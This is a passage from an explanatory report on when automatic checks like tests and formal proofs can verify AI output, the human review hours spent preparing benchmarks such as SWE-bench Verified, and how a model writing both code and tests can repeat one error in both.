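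### Suitable questions and the cost of preparing checks

Mechanical checks work best when someone can specify the correct result in advance or confirm it by calculation. A program can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, even if nobody knew the factors beforehand. It can't tell whether a summary leaves out something important or whether medical advice suits a particular patient, though it can check a dose calculation in that advice.

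Many proofs also have no formal version. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a model's attempts at ten research problems and notes that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. When a proof has no formal version, graders have to check its reasoning informally, step by step.

Running a test or checking a finished Lean proof takes little or no human time, so most of the human work is in preparation. SWE-bench Verified required 5,097 expert reviews, or about ten for each problem that OpenAI kept. The later audits required at least 828 reviews for SWE-bench Verified and about 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro. If each review took half an hour, the total would be nearly 3,700 hours.

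Like reference answers, tests take less work per verdict when developers reuse them. If 100 models attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the time spent on the original reviews would average about three minutes per verdict. A test for a single user's program lacks this advantage, and writing a thorough one may take longer than reading the code. Formalizing a theorem may likewise not be worth the effort if an expert could check the proof quickly.

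AI models can do some of the preparation. Ko and colleagues generated specifications for 250 formulas with three model calls each, but their system doesn't independently check that the specifications are correct. An error is most likely to go unnoticed when one model writes both the program and its tests, because the same mistake can appear in both. If a model applies the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, it would write a test that expects 1900 to be one, and its faulty function would pass.
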